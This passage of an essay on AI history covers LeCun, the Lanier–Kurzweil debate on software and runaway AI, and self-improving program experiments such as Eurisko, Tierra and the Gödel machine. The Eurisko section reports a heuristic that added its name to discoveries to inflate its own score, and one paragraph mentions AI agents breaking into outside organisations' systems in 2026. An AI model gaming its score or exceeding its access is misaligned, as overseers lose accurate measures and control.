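That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Dreyfus would have liked the conclusion, since he thought children play with blocks and water for years because they are learning thousands of typical cases. But Madeleine received none of this visual data, and her case is as much a problem for LeCun's argument as it was for Dreyfus's.

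LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to make mistakes in long answers because they produce one word at a time. If each word has a probability e of introducing an error, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1 percent, that is 37 percent after 100 words and practically zero after 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Recent models often do recover, since developers train them to check and revise their work. The Olympiad proofs of 2025 were much longer than 100 words.

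His alternative is a world model, a network that learns from video to predict what will happen next. It predicts a simplified summary of the scene and ignores unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf. A robot could try out actions in the model before performing them. In June 2025 his group at Meta trained such a network, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it succeeded 65 to 80 percent of the time at picking up and moving unfamiliar objects in new surroundings.

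Dreyfus would have had mixed feelings about LeCun's design. He followed Heidegger in thinking that skilled people usually need no inner model because they can look at the world and respond, whereas LeCun wants a model at the centre of the machine. But *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) also proposes that the machine first plan its actions step by step and then, with practice, learn to produce them directly, which is close to Stuart Dreyfus's account of how people progress from competence to expertise. LeCun also gave the machine built-in drives, comparable to hunger or pain, while Dreyfus had doubted that anyone could write down what people care about.

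LeCun and Dreyfus differ most over the future of AI. LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people in every field, and he expects people to keep control of them by building in the right objectives. Dreyfus thought a machine would have to become very much like us to be intelligent at all.

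## Lanier's evidence from the state of software

Jaron Lanier took his evidence from software that millions of people used every day, such as Microsoft Word and Windows, whereas Dreyfus had studied programs built by AI laboratories. Lanier published his objections in September 2000 on Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's essays. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) accepted that within about thirty years an ordinary computer might be a million times as fast as his own, but he doubted that anyone would know how to write software to match.

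In Damien Cave's *Artificial Stupidity*, an interview for the magazine Salon, Lanier recalled spending much of his twenties trying to make software that would not break whenever some small thing went wrong. He failed, and even the programs behind his own virtual-reality equipment often crashed.

### Cybernetic totalism

Lanier called the outlook he was attacking cybernetic totalism. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had used the word "cybernetic" to compare steering a ship with the feedback that controls a thermostat. Lanier admired the comparison, but objected to people who treated it as the only way to see the world. He attributed six beliefs to them:

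1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience doesn't exist, or doesn't matter.
4. Darwin's theory, or something like it, explains all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will improve the quality of computing as well as the quantity.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will soon overwhelm everything else, perhaps in about 2020.

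Lanier disputed all six claims, and his view of the third was close to Searle's. He thought the sixth followed from the ideas of the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but he wasn't sure either of them believed it. He suspected that any flaw in the forecasters' reasoning came from confusing ideal computers with real ones. Turing's universal machine runs any program perfectly, while a real computer crashes for reasons people cannot always trace. Lanier asked readers to judge this point separately from his philosophy.

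### Why faster hardware is not enough

A machine that designs its own successor needs software to start the process, and Lanier wrote that people had given "absolutely no evidence" of being able to write it. He thought the forecasters avoided this difficulty by assuming that computers would somehow become clever on their own, usually through a kind of artificial evolution. He enjoyed working on evolved programs, but after more than a decade of worldwide research they had done nothing to improve software in general.

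Lanier saw ordinary software getting worse in some ways as hardware improved. Programs grew to fill the available memory, and computers took longer to react to a keypress than they had fifteen years earlier. He had hated the Unix operating system in the 1970s, and he was appalled that investors in 2000 were placing their hopes in Linux, which he regarded as Unix under a new name. He admitted that he was being a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved. The computer scientist John Holland had made a similar remark about software at the Stanford symposium that April.

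Part of the explanation is that doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. For example, a program that compares every pair of items in a list makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 items and about 2 million for 2,000. In some problems, each added item doubles the work, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more item in the same time.

Lanier's own example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them by their contents. In about 1990 it took an hour. Ten years later he had a much faster laptop with a much larger disk, and the program had to run overnight. Disks had grown faster than the connections that carried data from them to the processor. He gave no figures, but invented ones show how this works. Suppose that the new disk held 100 times as much data and the computer could read it 10 times as fast:

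1 hour × 100 ÷ 10 = 10 hours

On these figures the new laptop still processes each file ten times as fast, so the example measures how long Lanier had to wait rather than how much work the machine did. In 2005 Apple added a search tool to its computers that updates the index whenever a file changes, so nobody has to leave the machine running overnight. That took a better program, which supports Lanier's view that better software was needed but not his pessimism about getting it.

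Lanier's other main complaint was what he called brittleness. A small mistake in a program can stop it completely, whereas a living thing would usually keep working, though less well. Programmers in a hurry build on old code that they don't fully understand, other people build on theirs, and soon the foundations are too expensive to replace. Lanier called this lock-in. He blamed the hurry partly on Moore's law, because companies rushed out new versions to take advantage of each new processor.

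In the last step of his case, Lanier distinguished the operating system, a layer of software that changes slowly, from the programs that run on it, which change quickly. Some of his colleagues imagined a neural network on a Linux computer that would grow until it had an insight and rewrote its own operating system. Lanier replied that in every known example, a layer that changes fast cannot change very much. Germs quickly evolve resistance to a drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

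Lanier asked whether software's problems came from people's mistakes or from the nature of software itself. He wrote that if the runaway scenario was at all credible, no question mattered more to the future of mankind. He didn't claim to have proved that the nature of software was the cause, and offered only "metaphorical support" for that view, mainly the slowness of evolution.

### Making people stupid

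Lanier also objected that a computer could pass the Turing test because the person judging it had become less intelligent, rather than because the computer had become more like a person, as was usually assumed. He thought people lowered themselves in this way whenever they put up with bad software. For example, Americans borrowed money they didn't need because simple programs gave better credit ratings to people with a record of borrowing. Microsoft Word also annoyed him by guessing what he wanted to type. In his interview with Cave, he said that when he tried to abbreviate "tele-immersion" as "tele-i", Word kept changing the last letter to a capital.

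Lanier concluded that accepting bad software and believing in AI amount to the same thing. This is a useful warning about any test that depends on a judge's impression, because people readily attribute understanding to a machine that talks. But it doesn't apply to every success. A judge's low standards can't have helped Deep Blue win at chess, and AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication algorithm is correct whatever anyone thinks of the system that found it.

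### A planet of helpdesks

Lanier expected that if hardware kept improving and software did not, almost everyone alive would eventually be looking after computers, on what he called a "planet of helpdesks". He joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the superintelligent robots, who would beg people to reboot them. He thought the self-copying machines in Joy's essay would probably either run old software, evolve as slowly as living things, or do new things but depend on people. In all three cases, people would stay in control, "for better or for worse".

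Lanier's own fear was inequality. He expected biotechnology to have the same software problems as computing, which would keep safe changes to a person's genes difficult and expensive. The rich might buy a near-immortality that nobody else could afford, and rich and poor might become almost different species. But he thought bad software would also make it harder for a lone criminal to design a plague, and he called the most annoying features of computers our best insurance for long-term survival.

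The incidents of 2026 are a reason to doubt this. The AI agents got into outside organisations' systems because computers are hard to secure. Poor software may make a dangerous machine slower to build, but it also makes other computers easier for that machine to break into.

### The replies on Edge

Edge asked members of its discussion group, the Reality Club, to respond. In a reply quoted at length in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices* (McCarty, 2000), the historian of technology George Dyson drew the opposite conclusion from Lanier's evidence. He noted that in 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann had shown how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Dyson thought the same would hold for bad code on good hardware, and that sloppy software might be the "primordial soup" from which something alive would develop, as life did from messy chemistry.

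Von Neumann's idea was to run several copies of a calculation and accept the majority's answer. If each of three copies is wrong 1 percent of the time, and they fail independently, at least two will be wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. But copies of a program share its mistakes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers when the company's software tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. Running more copies would not have helped. Staff at airlines and hospitals had to restart many of the machines by hand, much as Lanier had pictured. Evolution avoids this problem because living things differ from one another, while a software company usually tries to make every copy the same.

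In *Reply to Lanier* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a later exchange, the programmer Eric Raymond attacked the comparison with biology on different grounds, disputing that software is unusually brittle. His objection has some merit, since a single wrong letter in a person's DNA can cause sickle-cell disease.

Dennett asked whether the cybernetic totalists were wrong because their dream was impossible, or dangerous because they might succeed. He thought Lanier's essay made most sense if they were wrong but might, by trying, create something else that was evil. He also warned Lanier about his likely admirers, citing Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had criticised AI in 1976 and attracted many followers who understood almost nothing about computers and only wanted someone on their side.

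Rodney Brooks, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, told Lanier to give up the idea that people differ from machines in some fundamental way. His reply addresses Lanier's philosophy but not his argument about software. Harvey Blume complained in The American Prospect that respondents had haggled over practical matters and missed Lanier's real target, any theory that claims to explain everything. That may be a fair reading of the essay, but whether a runaway could happen depends on the practical matters.

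Fabulich (2000), in the mailing-list post *Re: Lanier's losing his edge?*, agreed with Lanier that Moore's law was not yet improving the quality of software, but expected this to change once computers had human-level intelligence. Somebody would first have to produce human-level software, however, and Lanier doubted that anyone could.

In his answer to the Reality Club, Lanier denied that fundamental intellectual achievement was inexorably speeding up. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), which he added after the two men spoke back to back at an event in Atlanta, he wrote that science advances in bursts, as physics did around 1900 and biology was doing in his own day. He also wrote that bigger and faster computers do not show that computer science is improving at the same rate. He suspected Kurzweil of choosing data points to fit his curves. By the same method, he wrote, a pessimist could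 start with Sputnik and Apollo, end with the recent failed Mars missions, and predict the end of space exploration.

### Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil (2001) replied the following summer in *One Half of an Argument*, where he criticised "engineer's pessimism", the mistake of judging a whole field by the difficulties of today's work. He recalled that in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many didn't believe anyone could finish in fifteen years. But if the annual amount doubles every year, the job takes about fourteen.

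He denied that complex software has to be unreliable. Programs landed aeroplanes and monitored patients in intensive care, and he knew of no crash that automatic landing software had caused. He invited Lanier to try a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that any remaining slowness in programs came from users asking for more functions, and that the delays would soon disappear if they stopped.

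His best figures came from his own field, speech recognition. In 1985, a $5,000 program knew 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program knew 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could follow continuous speech. The later program offered 10,000 times as many words per dollar. But Lanier had asked for a comparison that separated better software from better hardware, and this one doesn't, because the later program also ran on far faster processors.

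Kurzweil did separate them in another estimate. He wrote that three or four of his programmers could do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year, and he put the doubling time of programmers' productivity at about six years. If 3 people work for 3 months instead of 12 people for 12 months, the effort falls from 144 person-months to 9. That is a 16-fold gain, or four doublings in 25 years, which roughly matches his doubling time.

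Kurzweil concedes a good deal to Lanier. He thought hardware was doubling every year, which would make it about a billion times as good over thirty years, while programmers' productivity would improve 32-fold. That gain in productivity is impressive, but nobody could say whether it would enable a team to write a mind.

Kurzweil didn't think it would have to. He still expected the software to come from copying the brain, and cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing and used the model to pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil also used the brain to answer the complaint about rising costs. Its connections work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits, but it thinks in real time by carrying out an enormous number of operations at once, so he argued that the costs can't be prohibitive for every method. He expected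 the software to be ready in about 2030, ten years after affordable hardware.

Kurzweil also proposed a way round brittleness. His own programs used what he called self-organising methods, including neural networks, whose behaviour their designers often could not predict. He estimated that the human genome contains only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, while describing the brain's connections would take about a million times as much. The genome therefore can't list the connections, and instead specifies a process that starts with a great deal of randomness and organises itself through experience. If engineers could do the same, they could write a small program and let training produce the complexity. He agreed with Lanier that simply setting up a huge simulated evolution would not work, because it would get stuck on some mediocre solution.

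### How fast software improves

Some of the points in dispute can be measured. In 2017 the programmer Dan Luu timed how long various computers took to show a letter after he pressed a key. An Apple IIe from 1983 took 30 milliseconds, less than any later machine he tested, while several new ones took more than 100 milliseconds. Lanier was right about this delay, but few people would accept Kurzweil's invitation to go back to the Apple.

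In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT traced 113 families of algorithms, the methods programs use for tasks such as sorting a list, through decades of research papers. For large problems, 43 percent of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware did under Moore's law. Around half had improved little or not at all. Forecasters can therefore find examples of both fast and slow progress, and to predict AI they need to know how fast AI algorithms improve.

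In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The uncertainty was large, with halving times ranging from 5 to 14 months, or annual gains from 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold. In December 2025 Ho and a different group of colleagues used another method, which puts the results of many tests on a single scale, and got a faster rate that was still broadly consistent with earlier work. Even the slowest rate in the 2024 range is much faster than Kurzweil's six years for programmers, and faster than Moore's law.

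In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned what such figures mean. The 2024 estimate implied that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient in eleven years. Gundlach's group tested important innovations one at a time on small models and added estimates for others from the literature, but could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computing power. Including it let them explain a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, but only for very large models.

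So the progress was uneven and depended on hardware. Lanier had written that Moore's law would not overcome the problems of software without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and the transformer was one. He was wrong to treat the previous fifty years of software as a guide to the next fifty. Kurzweil was right that a solution would be found, though it was not a copy of the brain.

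### Training instead of programming

In 2000 Lanier allowed two exceptions to his complaint, and one of them, speech recognition, already relied on training with recorded speech. Training has since spread to most of AI, and it partly answers his question about who would write the software, because nobody wrote the rules by which a language model answers questions. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, can train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. The program has about 600 lines of code, and the trained network has 124 million connection strengths. Kurzweil made a very similar comparison between the genome and the brain.

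The 600 lines depend on a large amount of conventional code that other people wrote, usually including Linux. Building the largest models is also a huge engineering job, because thousands of processors have to work together for months and some will fail. People still write and repair much of the software that makes this possible, so training has created new kinds of programming work as well as replacing some of the old.

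Trained networks are less brittle, in Lanier's sense, than ordinary programs. A misplaced character can stop an ordinary program, but a language model can usually answer a question full of spelling mistakes. When it fails, it tends to produce a fluent wrong answer, which may be harder to notice than a crash, and engineers can't fix the problem by finding and correcting a faulty line. Lanier complained in his essay that AI researchers were losing interest in how their programs worked and turning the field into a craft. Many researchers now study how neural networks work internally, but nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrives at an answer, so part of his complaint still holds.

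His argument about layers has held up less well. The connection strengths of a neural network are a layer that changes fast, and between 2019 and 2026 language models went from writing short, rambling passages to writing working programs. The layers underneath changed much less in that time, and most of the models still used some form of the 2017 design. A fast layer can evidently change a great deal while the slow ones change little. The slow layers may still limit how far the fast one can go, but that is a much weaker claim than the one about germs and owls.

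### Code written by AI

The neural network on a Linux machine that Lanier dismissed in 2000 has become more plausible. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described using 16 copies of the company's model Claude to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. After about two weeks and $20,000, they had produced 100,000 lines of code, and their compiler could build a working version of Linux. He reported that towards the end, new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked before. This problem is familiar to human programmers and close to what Lanier meant by brittleness.

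In July 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI to port Bun, his widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Porting, which means rewriting a program for a different language or system, suits AI especially well because the old program already defines what the new one has to do and existing tests can check the result. Lock-in persists mainly because rewriting old code is slow, expensive work that nobody wants to do, so the port is still remarkable. If AI makes rewriting cheap, programmers could replace the underlying software that Lanier expected them to be stuck with. They would have more trouble with systems that lack good tests or whose users rely on the bugs.

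More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and make it work with everything else. Lanier's indexing program had the same kind of bottleneck, with one part of the system improving much faster than the part it depended on.

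The result may not carry over to runaway AI, because downloads depend on how many programs people want, and a company that uses AI to improve its own AI doesn't need customers for the intermediate code. But it still has to test and combine the code its AI writes. If those steps stay slow, a large gain in coding speed would produce a much smaller gain in the pace of AI research.

### Lanier on today's AI

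Lanier kept criticising software after his debate with Kurzweil. In *Jaron's World*, his column for *Discover* magazine, he argued that most software was bad and that programmers should learn from robots and bacteria (Lanier, 2007). He was working with Microsoft by then, years before it became one of the largest investors in language models. His focus has since shifted from whether anyone can write the software toward what people should call the result.

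In 2023 Lanier told UnHerd that it was saner and more practical to regard language models as "human social collaborations" than as alien intelligences, because they are made of text and pictures that people produced. *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that he gave the same message to a full lecture hall in April 2026, saying that people normally talk about AI as an object that does things, but that there was another way to think about it. In *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, a newspaper-style column published that July, Boran (2026) thought Lanier's ideas had become more prescient with age.

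Lanier calls the practical side of this thinking data dignity. *Jaron Lanier--There is no AI*, a reader's notes on his 2023 New Yorker essay of that name, quotes his proposal that digital material should stay connected with the people who want to be known for having made it. If a model produced a picture, for example, the system would trace which artists' work had mattered most, and those artists might receive a payment. According to the notes, the technology for this does not exist yet. Tracing is difficult because training mixes the influence of millions of works into the same connection strengths.

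Lanier also uses the idea against the runaway scenario. *Insanity Nexus*, Landymore's article about Lanier's 2023 interview with The Guardian, quotes him as saying that the notion of AI surpassing human ability is "silly because it's made of human abilities". He compared it to saying that a car can go faster than a human runner. He was more worried that people would use the technology to drive one another mad.

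However, the human examples used to build a system don't limit what it can do. Cars are faster than runners, and being a different kind of thing doesn't make them less dangerous to people in their path. Some systems don't use human examples at all. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games, and it beat one of the strongest conventional chess programs.

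In 2000 Lanier wrote that there was no difference between machine autonomy and "the abdication of human responsibility". He is persuasive that companies that release AI agents should not be able to blame the agents for what happens. But engineers still have to work out how to stop an agent that misbehaves, whoever is to blame.

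## Experiments with programs that improve programs

Researchers had spent more than twenty years on programs that invent or improve other programs by the time Lanier wrote that nobody had shown they could write the software for a runaway. A few had let a program rewrite itself. These experiments are the period's most direct evidence on premise 3 of the runaway argument, that a machine can improve its own design. They tended to produce surprising discoveries at first, then fewer and duller ones.

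### From AM to Eurisko

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, who later began Cyc, wrote a program at Stanford called AM, for Automated Mathematician, that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. AM started with 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, and 115 concepts about sets. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, and another was to look for extreme examples. AM went from combining sets to addition and multiplication, then to the inverse of multiplication, which gives a number's divisors. Looking for numbers with very few divisors, it found the primes. It then reached the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which Christian Goldbach had proposed in 1742.

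After about 200 discoveries, AM produced few good new concepts. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent, and AM began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

Lenat thought this was because AM's heuristics were about sets and it had no way to write new ones about numbers. In 1976 he started work on Eurisko, which stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so that it could change them by the same methods. If this worked, the program would become better at making discoveries as it ran, much as Good had expected of his machine.

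Lenat gave an example in *EURISKO* (1983). One heuristic was to generalise any operation that had often succeeded. Eurisko applied it to another heuristic, H12, and replaced an "and" in H12's conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was never really relevant in the added cases. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. After trying these rules, it kept two in some form.

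### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. A fleet could have up to 100 ships, each with about 50 features to choose, so no computer could try every design. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rule books, such as armour, agility and energy gun. Eurisko then designed fleets and simulated battles between them. After each battle it compared the winner with the loser and tried to turn the difference into a design rule.

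Lenat entered Eurisko's fleet in the national championship in July 1981, after about 10,000 simulated battles, although he had never played the game. Most other contestants brought about 20 large, fast, lightly armoured ships with one enormous gun each. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the fleet lost more ships than its opponent in every exchange of fire, but after four exchanges it still had 46 ships and the opponent had one. The fleet also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit, a design Eurisko derived from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round. Eurisko won the tournament, and most of its opponents gave up within minutes.

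The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and published the final version only about a week beforehand. Many of Eurisko's designs were now illegal, but its more general rules of thumb still applied, especially the one about going almost to an extreme. Eurisko won again with a very different fleet. The organisers told Lenat that they would stop holding the tournament if he entered and won a third time, so he stayed away.

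Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40 percent. The program ran overnight, and each morning he deleted the rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He admitted that Eurisko had found loopholes rather than principles of naval warfare. For example, under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people to the next lower power of ten, so 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, because human players designed fleets that would make sense in a real war.

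### What happened when Eurisko changed itself

The Traveller wins provide little evidence about premise 3, because a better fleet did not make Eurisko a better program. Lenat had also given Eurisko access to its own workings. He described its control loop, which chose what to work on next, in the same form as everything else so that Eurisko could rewrite it. He reported that this "has always resulted in bugs". Eurisko did better with small changes. It discovered that it could sometimes replace one test of equality with a faster one, which sped up parts of its code, but most of the replacements it tried introduced errors. Lenat compared a large program to a structure of thousands of pieces in unstable balance, which almost any random change will upset.

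Eurisko scored each heuristic's worth, up to about 1,000, and H59, one of the first heuristics it wrote, soon had almost the highest score possible. Lenat eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Ordinary safeguards wouldn't work because the heuristics could rewrite any code he added, so he set aside a small part of the program that the rest could not modify. He had found that a self-improving program may raise its own score instead of its ability, and he could prevent this only by limiting what it was allowed to improve.

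In a third case, Eurisko came up with the heuristic that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This case ended better than the first two because that heuristic was one of the first Eurisko eliminated.

### Why the discoveries stopped

In their paper *AM* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna raised doubts about how the program AM had achieved its results. They found its techniques somewhat obscure despite its impressive performance. Lenat replied in the same volume of the journal with John Seely Brown, who would later dispute premise 5 in his answer to Joy. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), they conceded that getting a program to discover new heuristics had been much harder than they expected, and traced the difficulty to the way AM represented its ideas.

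AM stored each concept as a short program in LISP, a language with close ties to mathematics. For example, it defined a set of sets as a set whose members are all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout that definition gives a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Small changes to short LISP definitions often produce meaningful mathematics, so AM could succeed with little guidance. But as each discovery built on earlier ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a blind change to that much code rarely produces anything useful.

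Heuristics were harder to improve through blind changes, because many of them contained more than a page of code. Lenat divided each one among dozens of small slots with specific purposes, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and blind changes began to work again. However, Lenat invented most of the kinds of slot himself. Eurisko added roughly one new kind for every seven heuristics it found, and it needed new kinds whenever it took up a new subject.

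Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, reimplemented parts of both programs and found a related fault. Haase (1987) argued in *Discovery Systems* that a program can keep making discoveries only if it can use each new concept to form the next. The AM heuristic that had led from sets to numbers did not meet this requirement. It turned collections of the same size into a standard form, which Lenat recognised as numbers, but it could do nothing with the result and never worked again. Haase's requirement is in effect a condition for premise 4, that the gains compound.

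These explanations are hard to confirm. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained in an online discussion that nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why AM succeeded and failed. Lenat did not publish Eurisko's code, so others could not rerun it. He concluded that such programs stalled because they knew too little about the world, and in 1984 he turned to Cyc.

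### Koza's brain-seconds

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, used more computing power and fewer heuristics. In genetic programming, which he developed from the late 1980s, a computer starts with a large population of random programs and scores each one on a task. The better programs have more offspring, which the computer makes by swapping parts between two parents or changing a part at random. The computer repeats this process for dozens of generations.

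To evolve an electronic circuit, for example, Koza began with a few wires and let each program specify which components to add and where. Other software simulated the circuits and measured how close each came to the behaviour he wanted. He called a result human-competitive if it met one of several criteria, such as matching a patented invention. One run reproduced a filter that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917, although nobody had shown the program any filters. A 1999 book by Koza and his colleagues listed 14 human-competitive results.

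Koza spoke at the symposium in April 2000 where Joy, Moravec and Kurzweil met their critics. Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000) reproduces unofficial notes taken there by Craig Kaplan. According to the notes, Koza assumed that the brain has about 10¹² connections, each of which takes about a millisecond to process information. He used the amount of work the brain does in one second as his unit, the brain-second:

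10¹² connections × 1,000 operations a second × 1 second = 10¹⁵ operations

Koza's estimate of the brain's speed is ten times Moravec's and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. His largest computer at about that time had 1,000 processors, each with a speed of 350 million cycles a second. If every cycle counts as an operation, the computer needed about 48 minutes to do what Koza estimated a brain does in one second, or one brain-second of work. Koza reported that his experiments began to match human designers when they used between one and three brain-seconds.

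This encouraged the forecasters, since it suggested that more computing power would bring more invention. But Koza had to choose the components and write the scoring method for each problem. The process also did not improve itself, because designing a better filter does not make genetic programming work better. Some researchers had considered evolving the evolutionary method too. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, proposed this in his 1987 student thesis, but the idea did not lead to runaway improvement.

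Koza's unit shows how small these experiments were. OpenAI has not said how much computing it used to train GPT-4, its language model of 2023, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ operations:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10¹⁰ brain-seconds, or about 630 years

The comparison is rough. GPT-4's training would equal about 6,300 years of a brain's computing on Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, but 32 years on Kurzweil's. An arithmetic operation on a chip also differs from a signal between neurons, and each of Koza's runs produced one design, while GPT-4's training produced a system with many uses. These differences are far too small to close a gap of about ten-billion-fold in computation. The experiments of 2000 were good evidence of what programs could discover with the computers of the day, but not of what they could do with far more computing power.

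### Tierra

Koza's programs evolved towards a goal he had set. Thomas Ray, an ecologist, wanted to see what evolution would do without one. In 1990, at the University of Delaware, he wrote a single program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, and released it into a simulated computer called Tierra. The copies contained occasional errors. When memory filled up, Tierra deleted the oldest programs first, along with those that made many mistakes. Nobody scored the programs, and any that copied themselves faster became more common.

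Several kinds of program that Ray had not designed soon evolved. Shorter programs appeared first, because they took less time to copy. Parasites of 45 instructions followed, which had lost their copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Some hosts evolved resistance to the parasites, and others evolved ways to take over the parasites' share of the processor.

But Tierra stopped producing novelties on that scale. Later programs were mostly shorter or more efficient versions of what had already evolved. Ray spread a new version of Tierra over a network of computers, hoping for a digital equivalent of the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appeared. The new version produced no such explosion. In 1997 Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues compared the fossil record with two evolving computer systems, one of them similar to Tierra, and found a qualitative difference.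 In the fossil record, evolution kept producing successful new forms in a way that it did not in the software.

Tierra comes closer than Koza's work to testing premise 3, because its programs and their method of reproduction changed together. It is also the better example for sceptics, since its promising early progress levelled off without anyone interfering. Still, Tierra's environment usually favoured small programs and did not select for intelligence.

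### Ray's objection to Kurzweil

Ray drew on this experience in "Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy", his chapter of the 2002 volume *Are We Spiritual Machines?* He accepted that computing power would some day reach the level of the brain but was not confident that performance would follow. He argued that chips become more powerful because engineers fit more components on them, but that their designs do not become more complex at the same rate. The largest programs already had tens of millions of lines of code, and he doubted that people could manage hundreds of millions.

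That limit did not hold for long. In 2016 Google engineers described a shared collection of about two billion lines of code, though it contained many separate programs. People had learned to manage it without help from artificial intelligence.

The fallacy in Ray's title is the assumption that an intelligent machine would be a copy of a human mind. He compared it to early cinema, when film-makers recorded stage plays because they did not yet know what else film could do. He argued that the brain is a chemical organ. Some of its signals pass between particular neurons, while others are hormones or gases that spread through the tissue, so a copy in metal and silicon could not work in the same way. He asked readers to imagine robots who have never heard of carbon-based life. If one of them showed the others a flask of methane, ammonia and water and asked whether they could make a computer out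 of it, none of them would think of neurons.

Ray proposed letting evolution find forms of intelligence that suit computers. He wanted nature reserves for digital organisms, running on idle processors, where people could look for useful programs as their ancestors had found wheat and silk. He acknowledged that evolving programs had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information. Kurzweil's figure for the human genome comes to about 180 million bits. Ray wrote that evolution in computers might be nearly as powerful as in nature or ten orders of magnitude weaker, and that nobody had evidence either way.

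He therefore objected that Kurzweil had presented an open question as a certainty, and on the evidence of 2002 he was right. He was also right to doubt the copied brain, but his own proposal was no more successful, since evolution in nature reserves played no part in developing later large language models.

In July 2002, ISCID, an organisation sympathetic to some of Kurzweil's critics, hosted a question-and-answer session with him about the book (*Live Moderated Chat*, 2002). A participant asked how computers could develop their own smart software if this meant solving problems too large for any exact method. Kurzweil answered that people don't solve such problems exactly either. A child learns to catch a ball by practising, without working out equations. This answers the objection about exact methods, but AM and Tierra had stalled even though neither was searching for exact solutions.

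### A machine that proves its improvements

Eurisko and Tierra made changes first and found out afterwards whether they helped. In 2003 Schmidhuber, by then at a research institute in Switzerland, described a machine that would do the opposite. His Gödel machine would change itself only after proving that the change was useful. It would work as follows:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, along with axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings, its own code and the goal it has to achieve.
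2. While the first program runs, a second one searches through possible proofs.
3. The search looks for a proof that making a particular change now will achieve more of the goal than leaving the code alone and searching further.
4. When it finds one, the machine makes the change. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the program that searches for proofs.

In step 3, the machine must prove that it would gain nothing by waiting for a better change. Otherwise it might accept the first improvement it found and so block a much better one. If the axioms are true, every change is good by the machine's own standard. A trick like H59's would fail as long as the goal concerned real results and not a score inside the program.

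Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. The search for proofs is a huge obstacle by itself. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and a useful proof about a real program would be far longer than that. A good search method could skip nearly all of them, but someone would first have to supply it. The machine also needs axioms that describe its world exactly, and few tasks outside mathematics come with such a description. Engineers adopted the transformer because it did better in tests, and nobody could have proved in advance that it would. Schmidhuber acknowledged that, because of Gödel's theorem, the machine could not adopt some useful improvements, since it could never prove they were useful.

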